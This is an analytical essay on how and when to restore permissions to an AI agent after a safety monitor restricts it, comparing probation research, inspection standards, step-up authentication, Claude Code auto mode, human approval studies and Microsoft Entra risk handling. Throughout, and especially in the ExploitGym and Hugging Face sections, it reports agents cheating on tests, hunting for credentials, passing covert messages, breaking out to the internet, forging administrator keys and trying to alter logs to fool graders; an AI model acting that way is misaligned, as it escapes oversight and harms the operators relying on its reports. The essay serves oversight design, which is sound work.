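Criminologists have asked how long someone must go without an arrest before an old offense no longer helps predict a new one. They measure this with the hazard rate, the chance that a person who has not been rearrested so far will be arrested now. *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (Blumstein and Nakamura, 2009) estimates when this rate falls to that of other people of the same age.

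They used the records of 88,000 people first arrested in New York state in 1980 to follow them for 25 years. The National Institute of Justice's *'Redemption' in an Era of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (2009) reports that, for people arrested at 18, the crossing point came after 3.8 years for burglary, 4.3 years for aggravated assault and 7.7 years for robbery. For robbery, it came after 8.5 years for people first arrested at 16 and 4.4 years for those first arrested at 20. The National Institute of Justice's *Potential for Redemption in Employment* (2011) reports that the estimates held up reasonably well for people arrested in 1985 and 1990 and in two other states.

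A stricter comparison is with people who have no record. *Scarlet Letters and Recidivism* (Kurlychek, 2006) found that people who offended six or seven years ago have a very similar risk of offending to people who never did. *Enduring Risk?* (Kurlychek, Brame and Bushway, 2007) studied people born in 1942 in Racine, Wisconsin, and found little or no difference in risk between those with old records and those with none.

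People with longer criminal records need more clean years before they resemble people without convictions. Bushway, Nieuwbeerta and Blokland (2011), in *Predictive Value of Criminal Background Checks*, found that young first-time offenders in Dutch data needed about 10 years, while people with extensive histories needed more than 20 or never got there. Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues (2022), in *Resetting Recidivism Risk Prediction*, are more optimistic. They found that, among more than a million people in North Carolina, even those who started with the highest risk came to resemble those who started with the lowest. Both findings can be true, because everyone in the North Carolina data had a conviction, while the Dutch study made its comparison with people who had none.

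These years don't translate into a number of agent actions, but the reason the risk falls carries over, at least in part. People change as they get older, find work or start families, and an agent's underlying model doesn't mature that way during a run. But a group's risk also falls because its riskiest members are arrested early and drop out of the clean group, leaving the safer ones, and this sorting works for agents too.

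Suppose half of all flagged agents cheat in 62.8% of runs and the other half in 0.8%. The overall rate would be about 32%. Among agents whose next run was clean, it would be about 18%, and among those whose next five runs were all clean, about 1.3%. The rate would fall because most of the frequent cheaters had been screened out, even though no agent had improved.

The sorting works only if bad agents misbehave while it is under way. It would fail with an agent that misbehaves only when it has access to credentials and currently has none.

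The first of two useful objections to this research concerns the meaning of "similar". CDIA (2010), a trade association for companies that sell consumer data, including background checks, points out that no universal figure determines when two people's risks are close enough. The association has a commercial interest in old records, but it is right about this. An employer hiring a childcare worker may reasonably demand a smaller difference in risk than one hiring a construction crew, and an agent that can delete a production database should have to meet a stricter standard than one that can only read prices.

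The other objection is that the comparison group can be unfair. In *Redeemed Compared to Whom?*, DeWitt, Bushway and colleagues (2017) examined 139,697 people who had taken entry-level jobs in long-term health care. Many workers without a record would have failed the standard that the earlier research set for workers with one. An employer might hire a 25-year-old with no record and reject a 30-year-old whose single conviction is nearly ten years old, even if the 30-year-old is less likely to be arrested. DeWitt and colleagues recommend holding everybody to the same acceptable level of risk.

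The same inconsistency could easily arise with agents. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs in Gray Swan's test. A company that runs such an agent without restrictions has little reason to keep restricting another whose estimated cheating rate has fallen to 1.3%, if the two do similar work and could do similar damage. It makes sense to estimate the rate when the agent next needs the permission. Bushway and colleagues call this the reset principle: a background check should estimate a person's risk as of the day of the check, not as of the last conviction.

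### Inspecting goods from a factory

Factories have for decades had precise rules for how a supplier earns back normal inspection after poor results. ISO 2859-1 is an international standard for checking batches of goods by testing a sample from each. Under its 1999 edition, a supplier usually starts under normal inspection. If inspectors reject two out of any five batches in a row, they move the supplier to tightened inspection, where a batch needs a better result to pass. The supplier returns to normal inspection after five accepted batches in a row. If total rejections under tightened inspection reach five, acceptance stops until the supplier has improved its process.

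Requiring only five passes in a row works best against suppliers who are clearly bad. A supplier whose batches each have a 50% chance of passing the tightened test has about a 3% chance of passing five in a row, but one whose batches each have a 90% chance will do it 59% of the time. A mildly bad supplier therefore gets through easily, as would the agent with the 4.1% cheating rate.

The standard handles false alarms and failure to recover better than most agent designs. A single rejected batch doesn't change anything, which limits the harm from a false alarm. The standard also specifies in advance what happens if the supplier doesn't recover, so no supplier stays in the stricter regime forever by passing some batches and failing others.

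Most importantly, the factory keeps making the same product under closer inspection, so inspectors get direct evidence about the thing that worried them. The equivalent for an agent would be to let it keep the permission it misused, but have a second monitor or a person check every use. This makes sense only if the check comes before the action and a miss wouldn't be a disaster. A deleted backup or a leaked password can't be undone the way a bad batch of screws can be returned.

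### Promotion and demotion for agents

Some organizations now propose managing agents as if they were employees on a career ladder. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) defines four levels:

| Level | What the agent may do | What it needs before promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read and report | At least 2 weeks |
| Junior | Act only after a person approves | At least 4 weeks, with people accepting more than 95% of its recommendations |
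| Senior | Carry out approved types of action, then notify people | At least 8 weeks without a critical incident |
| Principal | Act on its own within its domain | No higher level, but continuous checks |

Any significant incident automatically demotes a Principal agent. According to a summary on the site Agentic Trust, a critical incident sends an agent at any level back to Intern, three minor incidents in an evaluation period demote it one level, and a change to the underlying model resets the evaluation. If the summary is right, an agent that falls from Principal to Intern needs at least 14 weeks to return to Principal.

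The reset after a model change is sensible because the record comes from the old model's actions. The ladder also provides relevant evidence, because a Junior agent proposes real actions and people can see how it would use a permission before it has that permission.

The thresholds are less convincing because they set a minimum number of weeks but not of recommendations. An agent that made ten recommendations in four weeks would qualify if people accepted all ten, but it would need 59 acceptances in a row to show with 95% confidence that people would accept more than 95% of its recommendations. The Cloud Security Alliance also warns of approval fatigue at this level, and tired reviewers would raise the acceptance rate that earns the agent its promotion.

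Eight weeks without a critical incident is weaker evidence still. If incidents happen at random at a steady rate, eight weeks without one shows with 95% confidence only that they average no more than one every 2.7 weeks, a rate few companies would accept from a Principal agent.

Besides the count, the framework requires a security check, evidence of business value, a clean incident record and approval from named people before an agent is promoted. For the higher levels, someone must also have found the root cause of past incidents and verified the repair. Good conduct makes an agent eligible, but people decide whether to promote it, much as with probation. The published evidence that this works is thin. It comes mainly from one unnamed healthcare IT team whose agent moved from Intern to Junior, after which people approved more than 95% of its recommendations unchanged.

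The ladder is also built for an agent identity over months. It has nothing for an agent that needs its permissions back before breakfast.

### Returning permissions in stages

Within a single night, the operator should return suspended permissions in small steps, starting with those that could do the least damage. A coding agent might regain read access to the project, then the ability to edit it, then access to approved outside services, and finally the use of credentials. If the operator has misjudged the agent, the mistake would come to light while the agent could still do only limited harm.

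One falling risk score could control all of these steps. Gupta's payments agent, for instance, reached a score of 45 and needed one below 30 to read invoices. If each clean action reduced the score by 1%, the agent could read invoices again after 41 clean actions.

But the payments agent's job is to read invoices. Once it loses that ability, it has almost no way to take the 41 relevant actions needed to earn it back. A good-conduct rule has to leave the agent some useful work that resembles what it did wrong. For example, the payments agent could still read invoices, but only five a minute or only from an approved list.

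Each stage also needs its own count of good actions. Three hundred careful edits are good evidence that the agent edits carefully, but weak evidence about what it would do with a database password. With a single score, an agent could earn back a dangerous permission entirely through safe, easy work. That would be a poor design even if the agent did not intend to exploit it, and an agent with a hidden purpose could behave well until the last stage.

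Staged release also can't undo what has already happened. If the overnight agent had read a token before the monitor stopped it, good conduct afterward wouldn't remove the token from its working memory.

### Good conduct on the overnight job

At 22:00 the agent loses access to credentials and outside services, but it can still edit and test the project's code. If it took one action a minute, it would complete 299 clean actions by 02:59, three hours before the deadline. Nearly all of them would be edits and tests, so the company would learn little about how the agent responds to a failed login.

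The company could instead count login attempts, letting the agent retry every half hour while the monitor watches for another search. If the realistic alternative to a good agent is one that looks for tokens 62.8% of the time, five clean attempts are enough, and the fifth comes at 00:30. If the alternative does so 4.1% of the time, the company needs 49 clean attempts. Even at one attempt every ten minutes, the last would come at 06:10, ten minutes after the deadline.

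Both counts overstate the evidence for the agent's good conduct, because the attempts all come from one run. The agent remembers that the monitor blocked its first search, so the fifth clean attempt adds less evidence than the first.

Agents have one advantage over people on probation because a company can copy them. If it saved the run's state just before the login error, it could start 49 copies from that point in a test environment with worthless tokens and have results within minutes. If many of the copies went searching, the tendency would be clear. If none did, that would be better evidence than a night of retries, although the copies would still share the same files and the agent might recognize the test.

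If the agent passes, the company could first return access to approved outside services, and then to the one login that belongs to the project. It has no reason to let the agent search unrelated configuration files, because the job never required them. If the error came from an outage that is over by 00:30, the agent has five and a half hours left and may well finish on time. But if the project's login has expired, good conduct won't renew it, and the agent will have to wait for someone with the authority to issue a new one.

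## The case for requiring a fresh authorization

Requiring re-authorization means the restriction lasts until someone entitled to grant permission does so again. If the overnight agent's login has expired, the job's owner may be able to renew it in two minutes, and could decide then whether to restore the agent's other permissions.

The main advantage of requiring a fresh authorization is speed, because the owner only has to decide what the agent may do next, not reconstruct the whole run. The owner also has information that the monitor lacks, such as whether the tokens belong to the project. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its monitor had let through in the March tests, the monitor had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might have asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change without agreeing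 that it could overwrite the project's history, and the user is the best person to say what they meant.

Re-authorization also makes somebody responsible. A one-hour hold ends at 23:00 without anyone deciding that the agent should continue, but an approval carries the owner's name, and the owner may have to explain it later. That gives the owner a reason to check carefully, though not always a strong one, because the owner also wants the job done by 06:00 and other people may bear most of the damage if the agent deletes a shared database.

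### Asking for a stronger login

Many online services already ask for fresh permission before a sensitive action. A bank might let a customer check a balance with this morning's login but ask for a fingerprint before a large transfer. Requiring stronger or more recent proof of identity in this way is called step-up authentication.

Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, set out a standard way to make the demand, also known as RFC 9470. It builds on OAuth, a system that lets people authorize an application to act for them without giving it their password. After the person logs in, an authorization server gives the application an access token, which the application presents with each request. A step-up then works as follows:

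1. The application presents its token and asks a service for something sensitive.
2. The service decides that the login behind the token is too weak or too old. It refuses the request and replies with a challenge that lists the kinds of login it would accept, the maximum age of the login in seconds, or both.
3. The application sends the person to the authorization server to log in again.
4. The authorization server issues a new token that records how and when the person logged in.
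5. The application repeats its request with the new token.

In one of Bertocci and Campbell's examples, the maximum age is five seconds, so the person practically has to log in for that one request.

An application can often renew its token without involving the person, but renewal doesn't change the recorded login time. Suppose the overnight job's owner logged in at 18:00. At 22:00 the agent might hold a token only a few minutes old, but the login behind it is four hours old. A service that requires a login from the past hour will refuse the agent's request, even if the agent renews the token again.

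The new token can also be short-lived, and the application can keep the old one for routine work, so the owner could approve one sensitive request without giving the agent wider permissions for the rest of the night.

RFC 9470 doesn't cover how a service decides that a request is risky. Bertocci and Campbell warn that a malicious service could abuse its power to make people log in again. With agents, an attacker could plant text that triggers repeated flags until the owner stops reading the authorization requests.

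### How recent a login has to be

NIST, the US agency for technical standards, publishes guidelines for digital identity that federal agencies follow. The part on logins, SP 800-63B-4, limits how long a session can last before the person has to log in again. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* sets different limits depending on how sure the service needs to be of the person's identity:

| Confidence in the person's identity | Longest time between logins | Longest time without activity |
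|---|---|---|
| Basic | 30 days | No limit required |
| High | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Very high | 12 hours | 15 minutes |

The 12-hour limit is mandatory, and the others are recommendations. An earlier version, reproduced in OpenID Foundation Japan's *Authenticator Assurance Levels*, set the middle level's limits at 12 hours between logins and 30 minutes without activity. NIST has since doubled both, so the exact numbers are probably a matter of judgment.

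NIST's *Session Management* says the limits exist to confirm that the person is still there and hasn't, for example, walked away without logging out. The owner of an overnight job has walked away on purpose. NIST counts activity by the person, so at the middle level the owner's session would end an hour after they stopped working. The agent can carry on because its access token may remain valid long after the person has left. NIST therefore tells services not to treat a token alone as a sign that the person is present.

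*AI Identity* (2026) traces the difficulty to OAuth, which was designed for a user who is present to consent when an application requests it. Agents often act long after the user's last interaction. Even a very recent login would show only that the user was present, not that they had seen what the agent is about to do.

If a service notices signs of fraud during a session, NIST recommends asking the person to log in again, ending the session or alerting support staff. A new login is a good test of whether a thief has taken over the session, because a thief probably can't log in. It is a much weaker test of an agent, because the owner logs in even though the agent is the one under suspicion.

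### Telling other services what has changed

An agent may use a dozen services in one night, and a service that detects a problem needs a way to alert the others. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops standards for digital identity, approved a common format for these alerts. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) covers "human or robotic users".

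One type of CAEP message reports that a session has been revoked. Another reports a change in assurance, meaning the person has switched to a stronger or weaker way of logging in. If someone logs in to one service with only a password and later to a second service with a password and a one-time code, the first service can receive a message about the stronger login. Another type reports a change in risk level, which can be low, medium or high.

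Keeping assurance and risk separate makes sense for agents. If the owner logs in with a fingerprint at 22:05, every service gets stronger evidence of the owner's identity but no information about the text in the agent's working memory.

Gupta makes the same distinction in the design for the payments agent. The agent's risk score rises by 30 points when the login of the employee it works for becomes weaker but doesn't fall when the login becomes stronger, so a fresh login wouldn't end the agent's suspension.

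Services could use CAEP to signal the end of a restriction, since its risk messages can report a fall from high to low. But Gupta's sample code doesn't subscribe to those messages, and services have no standard way to decide when risk has fallen, because CAEP leaves that to each sender.

### How Claude Code asks for permission

Claude Code's auto mode combines automatic blocking with re-authorization. If the monitor blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action, according to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation.

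Anthropic explained in September that any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks. The total block count lasts for the whole session and resets only when it reaches 20 and causes a pause. Users can't change either limit.

The limit on total blocks catches an agent that the limit on consecutive blocks would miss. Suppose the monitor blocks two actions, allows one, blocks two more, and so on. The agent never reaches three blocks in a row, but it reaches 20 in total on its 29th action. At the 0.4% false alarm rate from the March tests, a harmless agent would take about 5,000 actions on average to reach 20 blocks.

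Three independent false alarms in a row would be extremely unlikely at that rate, so a streak probably has a common cause. Either the agent keeps trying to cross a boundary or the monitor keeps making the same mistake. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the monitor lacks information about the user's systems. If so, the user is a good person to ask for that information.

The user is asked only whether one command may run, but saying yes also ends the pause for the rest of the session. Someone who thinks they are allowing a single upload also gives up reviewing the agent's later actions. The monitor still checks those actions, but it would be better to ask separately whether the command may run and whether the pause should end.

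Users can also approve a blocked action by typing a message, but under stricter rules. The message has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) isn't enough, because it doesn't name the branch. The approval normally covers one action, and the monitor will block the next one unless the user has clearly given standing permission.

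Some blocks stay in place whatever the user types. By default, Anthropic blocks sending private code or secrets to an outside address in this way. A user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. That extra step is useful because it is hard to do by accident.

A user can set a restriction in the same way, for instance by telling the agent not to deploy anything before a review. Only the user can lift it, and the agent's belief that the review is over doesn't count. The monitor finds the restriction by rereading the conversation before each decision. When a conversation gets too long, Claude Code summarizes it, and if the summary leaves out the user's message, the restriction ends although nobody lifted it. This is a real risk in an overnight run, and Anthropic recommends a permanent rule in the settings for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

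The software also has to identify who is giving permission. Claude Code used to treat messages from scheduled tasks and other programs as if the user had typed them, so an automatic message could approve a waiting action. Anthropic fixed this in June 2026, according to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.183*. In October, Anthropic changed the list of recently blocked actions so that Claude Code rejects an approval there if the user can't read the whole command, even if only because the window is too short.

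Nobody can answer a permission request during an unattended run. In March 2026, Claude Code ended the run when it reached either limit. By November, it only refused the action and let the agent continue, unless the operator had connected a tool that could answer permission requests. Since November 6, users have also been able to choose similar behavior for ordinary sessions, so that an action that needs approval fails at once and the agent moves on.

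The change improves availability, because a few false alarms no longer ruin a night's work. But it also means that re-authorization stops restricting the agent when nobody is there, which is when the owner is least able to notice. An agent that has reached the limit by trying 20 dangerous things can try a 21st, and the only protection is the monitor's next decision.

### How carefully people approve

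Re-authorization works only if people sometimes say no. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the text of the prompt was different, so approving it did no harm.

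The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's monitor blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers approved 85% of the commands that the monitor blocked. This is worrying for re-authorization, which asks people about those same commands. The testers also caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the monitor missed, so adding a human check to every action would have helped very little.

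People also became less careful as they answered more prompts. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed the same.

The formula for a quiet hold can also show how much an approval lowers the probability of harm, which depends on how carefully the person reads. Let $F$ now be the probability that the person refuses a harmful request, and assume that the person never refuses a harmless one. If the probability of harm starts at 20%, approval from a person as careful as the average tester lowers it to about 18%. Approval from someone who has already answered 50 prompts lowers it to about 19%. Approval from a reviewer who caught 89% of dangerous requests would lower it to 2.7%.

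The 13.6% may not hold for the overnight job. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything. An engineer reviewing a command that affects their own database might be much more alert.

The fall from 17% to 5% has another possible explanation. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points. Those who had answered 50 prompts may have clicked through them quickly from the start.

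Most importantly for re-authorization, the testers saw the command among ordinary requests, and nobody told them that a monitor had objected to it. A person who gets a message at 22:00 saying that the monitor has restricted an agent for trying to collect access tokens will probably read more carefully. The study is strong evidence against asking people to approve every action, but weaker evidence against asking them after a monitor flags one.

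The study does raise a problem for Claude Code's own backstop, which pauses auto mode after repeated blocks and leaves the user to review commands. In the test, human reviewers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the automated reviewer stopped 89%. The pause may make the user more careful, but Anthropic's figures don't show whether that makes up the difference.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment, but a model graded the harm, and users chose their own settings. People who choose manual approval may do riskier work.

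Other researchers have found similar problems with approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. These reports show how approval can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, because people rarely report the times when it worked.

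### Asking rarely and about more

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that an agent presents before it starts work, but only 3% of requests to perform a single action. A plan comes up less often, covers more of the task and is easier to judge against what the user wanted.

The difference is encouraging because it shows that people can still say no, and do so when a request gives them something to think about. It doesn't show that they are 13 times better at spotting danger in plans. A user may reject a plan because it is clumsy or too expensive, or because they have changed their mind. Most single requests are probably harmless, so approving 97% of them could be right.

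*From Delegation to Action Approval*, a 2026 study of how developers work with coding agents, cites Claude Code usage data in which more experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted their agents more often. They may be saving their attention for moments when something looks wrong. This habit is sensible during the day, but users can't interrupt an agent while they are asleep.

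A request to end a restriction should therefore explain what happened and what the agent plans to do, because an owner who sees only the next command has to guess both. The overnight agent could report that the project's login failed and that the monitor blocked a search for other tokens, then ask to use a renewed login until 06:00. The owner could approve the login and refuse the search.

The wording of the authorization request also matters. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), the prompts describe the action without recommending approval. That is a good rule for any request, especially one from an agent under suspicion.

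### What the owner can vouch for

A fresh login can prove who is asking, and a clear request can show what the person agreed to. Their value as evidence about the agent's safety depends on why the agent took the risky action.

Re-authorization works well if the agent was overeager. The main problem with the action was that the owner hadn't agreed to it, and the owner can now agree or refuse. But approving one named login won't make the agent less eager, and the agent may overstep again at the next obstacle, which is a good reason to keep the approval narrow.

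An honest mistake is harder to catch with a fresh authorization, because the owner may share it. If the agent thinks a shared database is a test copy, the owner will catch the error if they know better, but will approve the deletion if they believe the same thing. Verifying the owner's login doesn't prevent this. It would be better to ask someone from the team that runs the database.

An attacker who hijacks an agent through injected instructions doesn't need to steal the owner's password if the agent can persuade the owner to log in and approve a re-authorization request. A person who answers a prompt can usually read the agent's explanations, whereas Claude Code's monitor never sees them. The software around the agent should therefore write the request from its own records.

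The owner knows least about misalignment, because somebody who has run one model on one project can't tell from a failed login whether the model tends to be reckless across thousands of other runs. The owner can accept responsibility for the risk, but doing so doesn't reduce it.

The owner also needs the right to give the permission. *AI Identity* describes the principle that each step of delegation can narrow the set of permitted actions but never widen it. If the tokens the agent found belong to another team and the owner has no right to use them, the owner can't authorize the agent to use them either, even if the owner is entitled to run the job.

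### A message at 22:00

The overnight job needs a way to reach an owner who is no longer at the computer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a suitable method, Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication. The agent's software sends a request through a separate channel, such as the owner's phone. The agent can continue with other work while it waits, checking for an answer from time to time.

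Suppose the owner answers at 22:02. The project's login has expired, so the owner logs in again and lets the agent use that login until 06:00, but the agent still may not search for other tokens. The agent has lost two minutes and has almost eight hours left, which is a better result than any fixed hold or required count of clean actions could give.

If the owner is asleep, the agent can keep editing and testing code, but anything that needs the login has to wait. An answer at 05:00 would leave one hour, and one at 08:00 would come too late. After a seven-hour wait, the agent may have a different use for the login, so the software should update the request before the owner sees it.

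With its November settings, Claude Code wouldn't send that message by itself in an unattended run. It would block the search and let the agent continue. The company would have to connect its own tool to send requests to the owner.

The company could avoid some late messages by asking the owner earlier. Before leaving at 18:00, the owner could approve a plan for a failed login. The agent would try again twice, ask for a new login by phone, and otherwise skip that part and report it in the morning. The owner would decide this while awake and able to consider the whole task. A plan can't cover everything, but expired logins are common enough to include.

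None of this shows the owner why the agent went looking for tokens. If it was following an instruction in a file, that instruction will still be in its working memory when it receives the new login at 22:02, and it could misuse that login as well. Checking for this means reading the files and the record of the run, which takes longer than two minutes and may require someone other than the owner.

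## The case for keeping the restriction until a person has investigated

Under this rule, the restriction lasts until a person has found out why the agent searched for tokens. The owner who answers the phone at 22:02 only decides what the agent may do next, while an investigator examines what the agent did and why. The four possible causes of the search need different remedies, so it is hard to choose a remedy without knowing the cause.

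The obvious drawback is that an investigation takes time and somebody has to do it.

### Repairs without an explanation

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is strong evidence for this rule. OpenAI's technical report, published that August, complicates Raftari's account of it. When port scanning triggered an alert on June 27, responders did investigate. They traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and found that its agents were using the shared software store to leave each other messages and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

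Someone had an important part of the explanation a week before the outage, but the leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Testing resumed on July 7, after their teams had repaired the store, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on July 8.

The repairs addressed how the agents had broken in, but not why they kept trying. OpenAI later traced much of the reason to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck kept looking for another way to get the answer, and closing one route did not remove their reason to look for the next.

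If the July 5 responders had known this, they could have removed the unsolved tasks before restarting. Removing them might not have been enough, because OpenAI also found that the main model had increasingly learned to cheat and to probe its surroundings during training, but it would have been a better reason to restart than repairing the software store.

Explaining an incident thoroughly can take weeks. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on July 20 and published its findings 37 days later. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and one from Redwood Research also investigated. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and focused on about one week of activity, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A single blocked search for tokens should be much easier to explain, but explaining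 it would probably still take longer than the two minutes spent on an approval.

### How Microsoft flags an agent

Many companies manage logins and permissions with Microsoft Entra. Its ID Protection feature learns what an agent normally does and marks the agent as risky when its activity looks suspicious. Microsoft lists these triggers:

- The agent tries to use resources it doesn't usually use.
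- It signs in far more often than usual.
- It tries and fails to reach something it has no permission to use.
- It signs in on behalf of a person whose own account is at risk.
- Its activity matches a known attack pattern.
- An administrator confirms that someone has compromised it.

Nearly all of these concern sign-ins and access to company resources. If the overnight agent searches files on a machine it already controls, Entra might never detect it, so the coding tool's own monitor has to raise that flag.

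The detections are also "offline", which means Microsoft makes them after a sign-in instead of during it. The first suspicious sign-in can therefore succeed.

Marking an agent as risky restricts it only if the company has a policy that blocks agents at a chosen risk level (low, medium or high). Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents* warns that without such a policy, a compromised agent can keep working indefinitely after Entra has flagged it. Microsoft provides a policy that blocks high-risk agents, and a company can add its own for medium-risk ones.

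The block has gaps. Entra checks the policy when the agent requests an access token, so a token the agent already holds may keep working for a while. According to Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies*, these policies apply when an agent uses its own identity but not when it acts on behalf of a signed-in person. An agent that works both ways could therefore lose the access it has under its own identity and keep the access it has on a person's behalf.

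### Four ways to answer a flag

An administrator who opens the report on a risky agent has four main choices:

| Choice | When to use it | Effect on the agent now | Effect on later detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm safe | The flag was a false alarm | Risk level falls to none | Entra tries not to flag similar activity |
| Dismiss risk | The activity was real but harmless, or no longer matters | The current risk stops counting | Entra keeps flagging similar activity |
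| Confirm compromise | Someone has taken over the agent | Risk level rises to high, which triggers any policy that blocks high-risk agents | Entra adds the confirmation to the agent's detections |
| Disable | The agent has to stop | The agent can't sign in anywhere through Entra | Microsoft describes no change |

An administrator can end a block that depends on the risk level by choosing either "dismiss risk" or "confirm safe". Suppose Gupta's payments agent read its burst of invoices because an auditor had asked for them. If the administrator dismisses the risk, the agent can resume work and another burst will still raise a flag. Confirming the agent as safe also lets it resume work, but Entra may not flag the next burst, even if a thief causes it, so a mistaken "confirm safe" does more damage than a mistaken dismissal.

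Microsoft tells administrators to investigate before deciding whether to dismiss a risk, but they can dismiss it directly from the report. For human accounts, Microsoft also offers a script that dismisses the risk for every risky user in an organization at once. A record that somebody dismissed a risk is therefore weak evidence that anybody investigated it.

A company that wants a real investigation has to require more than a click to lift the restriction. It could ask the reviewer for a short written finding that gives the likely cause, the evidence for it and what has changed since the flag. A reviewer who can't identify the cause would have to say so, and the restriction would stay.

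### Why people can clear their own risk

Entra treats people more leniently. If company policy allows it, a person can clear a suspicious sign-in by passing multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code on a phone. If the whole account is at risk, the person can usually clear the risk by changing the password securely. Microsoft recommends allowing this where possible, which saves administrators a lot of work.

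This works because a thief probably doesn't have the owner's phone, and a new password shuts out anyone who only had the old one.

Blocking access is the only control available for an agent identity because, according to Microsoft, "there's no interactive remediation possible". The agent can't use a phone to prove its identity. Even if it could, that would protect only against someone using stolen credentials, not against an agent that misbehaves on its own.

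In January 2026, *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026) recorded that human users no longer automatically clear several detections related to stolen tokens by passing multifactor authentication. This is probably because a thief who steals a token after its owner has logged in also gets the proof that the owner passed the second check.

### Whether risk should expire

In 2024, Microsoft stated in its documentation for human accounts that risk doesn't expire, because intruders often stay in a customer's systems for a long time before they step up an attack.

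A serious objection to a fixed hold is that an intruder can wait it out. If the probability of harm starts at 20% and half of all intruders wait longer than the hold, a hold with no suspicious activity lowers that probability only to about 11%. An intruder who knows how long the hold lasts can wait for it to end, in which case the company learns nothing from the lack of activity.

By June 2026, Microsoft had relaxed the rule and was closing low risk ratings on human accounts after six months without an increase. Medium and high ratings still stay until the person clears them under a risk policy or an administrator dismisses them. This seems a reasonable compromise, because low ratings are probably numerous and mostly harmless.

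Microsoft's page on risky agents gives no rule about expiry. The argument about patient intruders still applies when someone steals an agent's credentials, because a thief can wait as easily with an agent's account as with a person's. A planted instruction can also sit in a file for months until an agent opens it.

What an overeager agent leaves behind can be dangerous long after its run ends, even though the agent isn't waiting for a restriction to expire. On July 13, OpenAI's agents obtained a signing key that let them forge administrator credentials for the software store. On July 19, agents in a separate run, using a different model, found key material and forging code that earlier activity had left in a readable part of the store, and used them to become administrators again. Nobody had planned this. A five-day hold on the first run would already have expired, and somebody still had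 to find the leftover key and replace it.

### Flags that outlast their evidence

Microsoft keeps the details of detections for up to 90 days, so if low risk on a human account takes six months to close, the details are unavailable for roughly the last three months. Microsoft's report on risky sign-ins by human accounts goes back only 30 days, according to its *How To*.

An administrator in the Microsoft forum thread *What is your SOP for old risky users?* describes taking over organizations with accounts that Entra had flagged years earlier. The administrator can no longer find out what caused the flags, so they look for the accounts in lists of leaked passwords and check when each person last changed their password. This is one anecdote, but the same problem will occur anywhere that flags are kept longer than the logs that would explain them.

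An old flag on an agent is harder to resolve, because there may be no leaked password to look up. The company could retire the identity and issue a new one with new credentials, but it still wouldn't know whether any harm had been done under the old one. It would do better to export the risk data to longer-term storage, which Microsoft allows, and to require a review within 30 days of any flag.

Microsoft is also testing an optional policy for idle agents. It notifies an agent's owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*. A blocked agent that can't sign in would presumably count as idle. If so, an agent whose flag was forgotten would eventually be deleted rather than released. That is safer, but its owners could lose a useful agent.

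### What an investigator can see

Microsoft gives fairly thorough instructions for investigating a human account. The investigator compares the sign-in with the person's usual applications, devices and locations, looks for related alerts, and asks the person whether they recognize the sign-in. Microsoft warns that the intruder may control the person's email, so the investigator should ask through another channel.

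Some of this works for agents, but the location of a cloud server reveals little about why an agent searched for tokens. The investigator can ask the agent, though its answer may be wrong or misleading. The best evidence is the record of the run, including the files the agent read, the commands it issued and any reasoning the software saved.

Organizations differ in how much of that record they have, and even OpenAI's was uneven. OpenAI could reconstruct the July events in detail, often to the minute. Its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their message logs to fool the automated graders, but no attempt that OpenAI observed changed the logs that graders and monitors ultimately used. The models wrote very openly about these attempts in their reasoning, so an investigator should have access to that reasoning, even if a monitor that blocks actions in real time does not.

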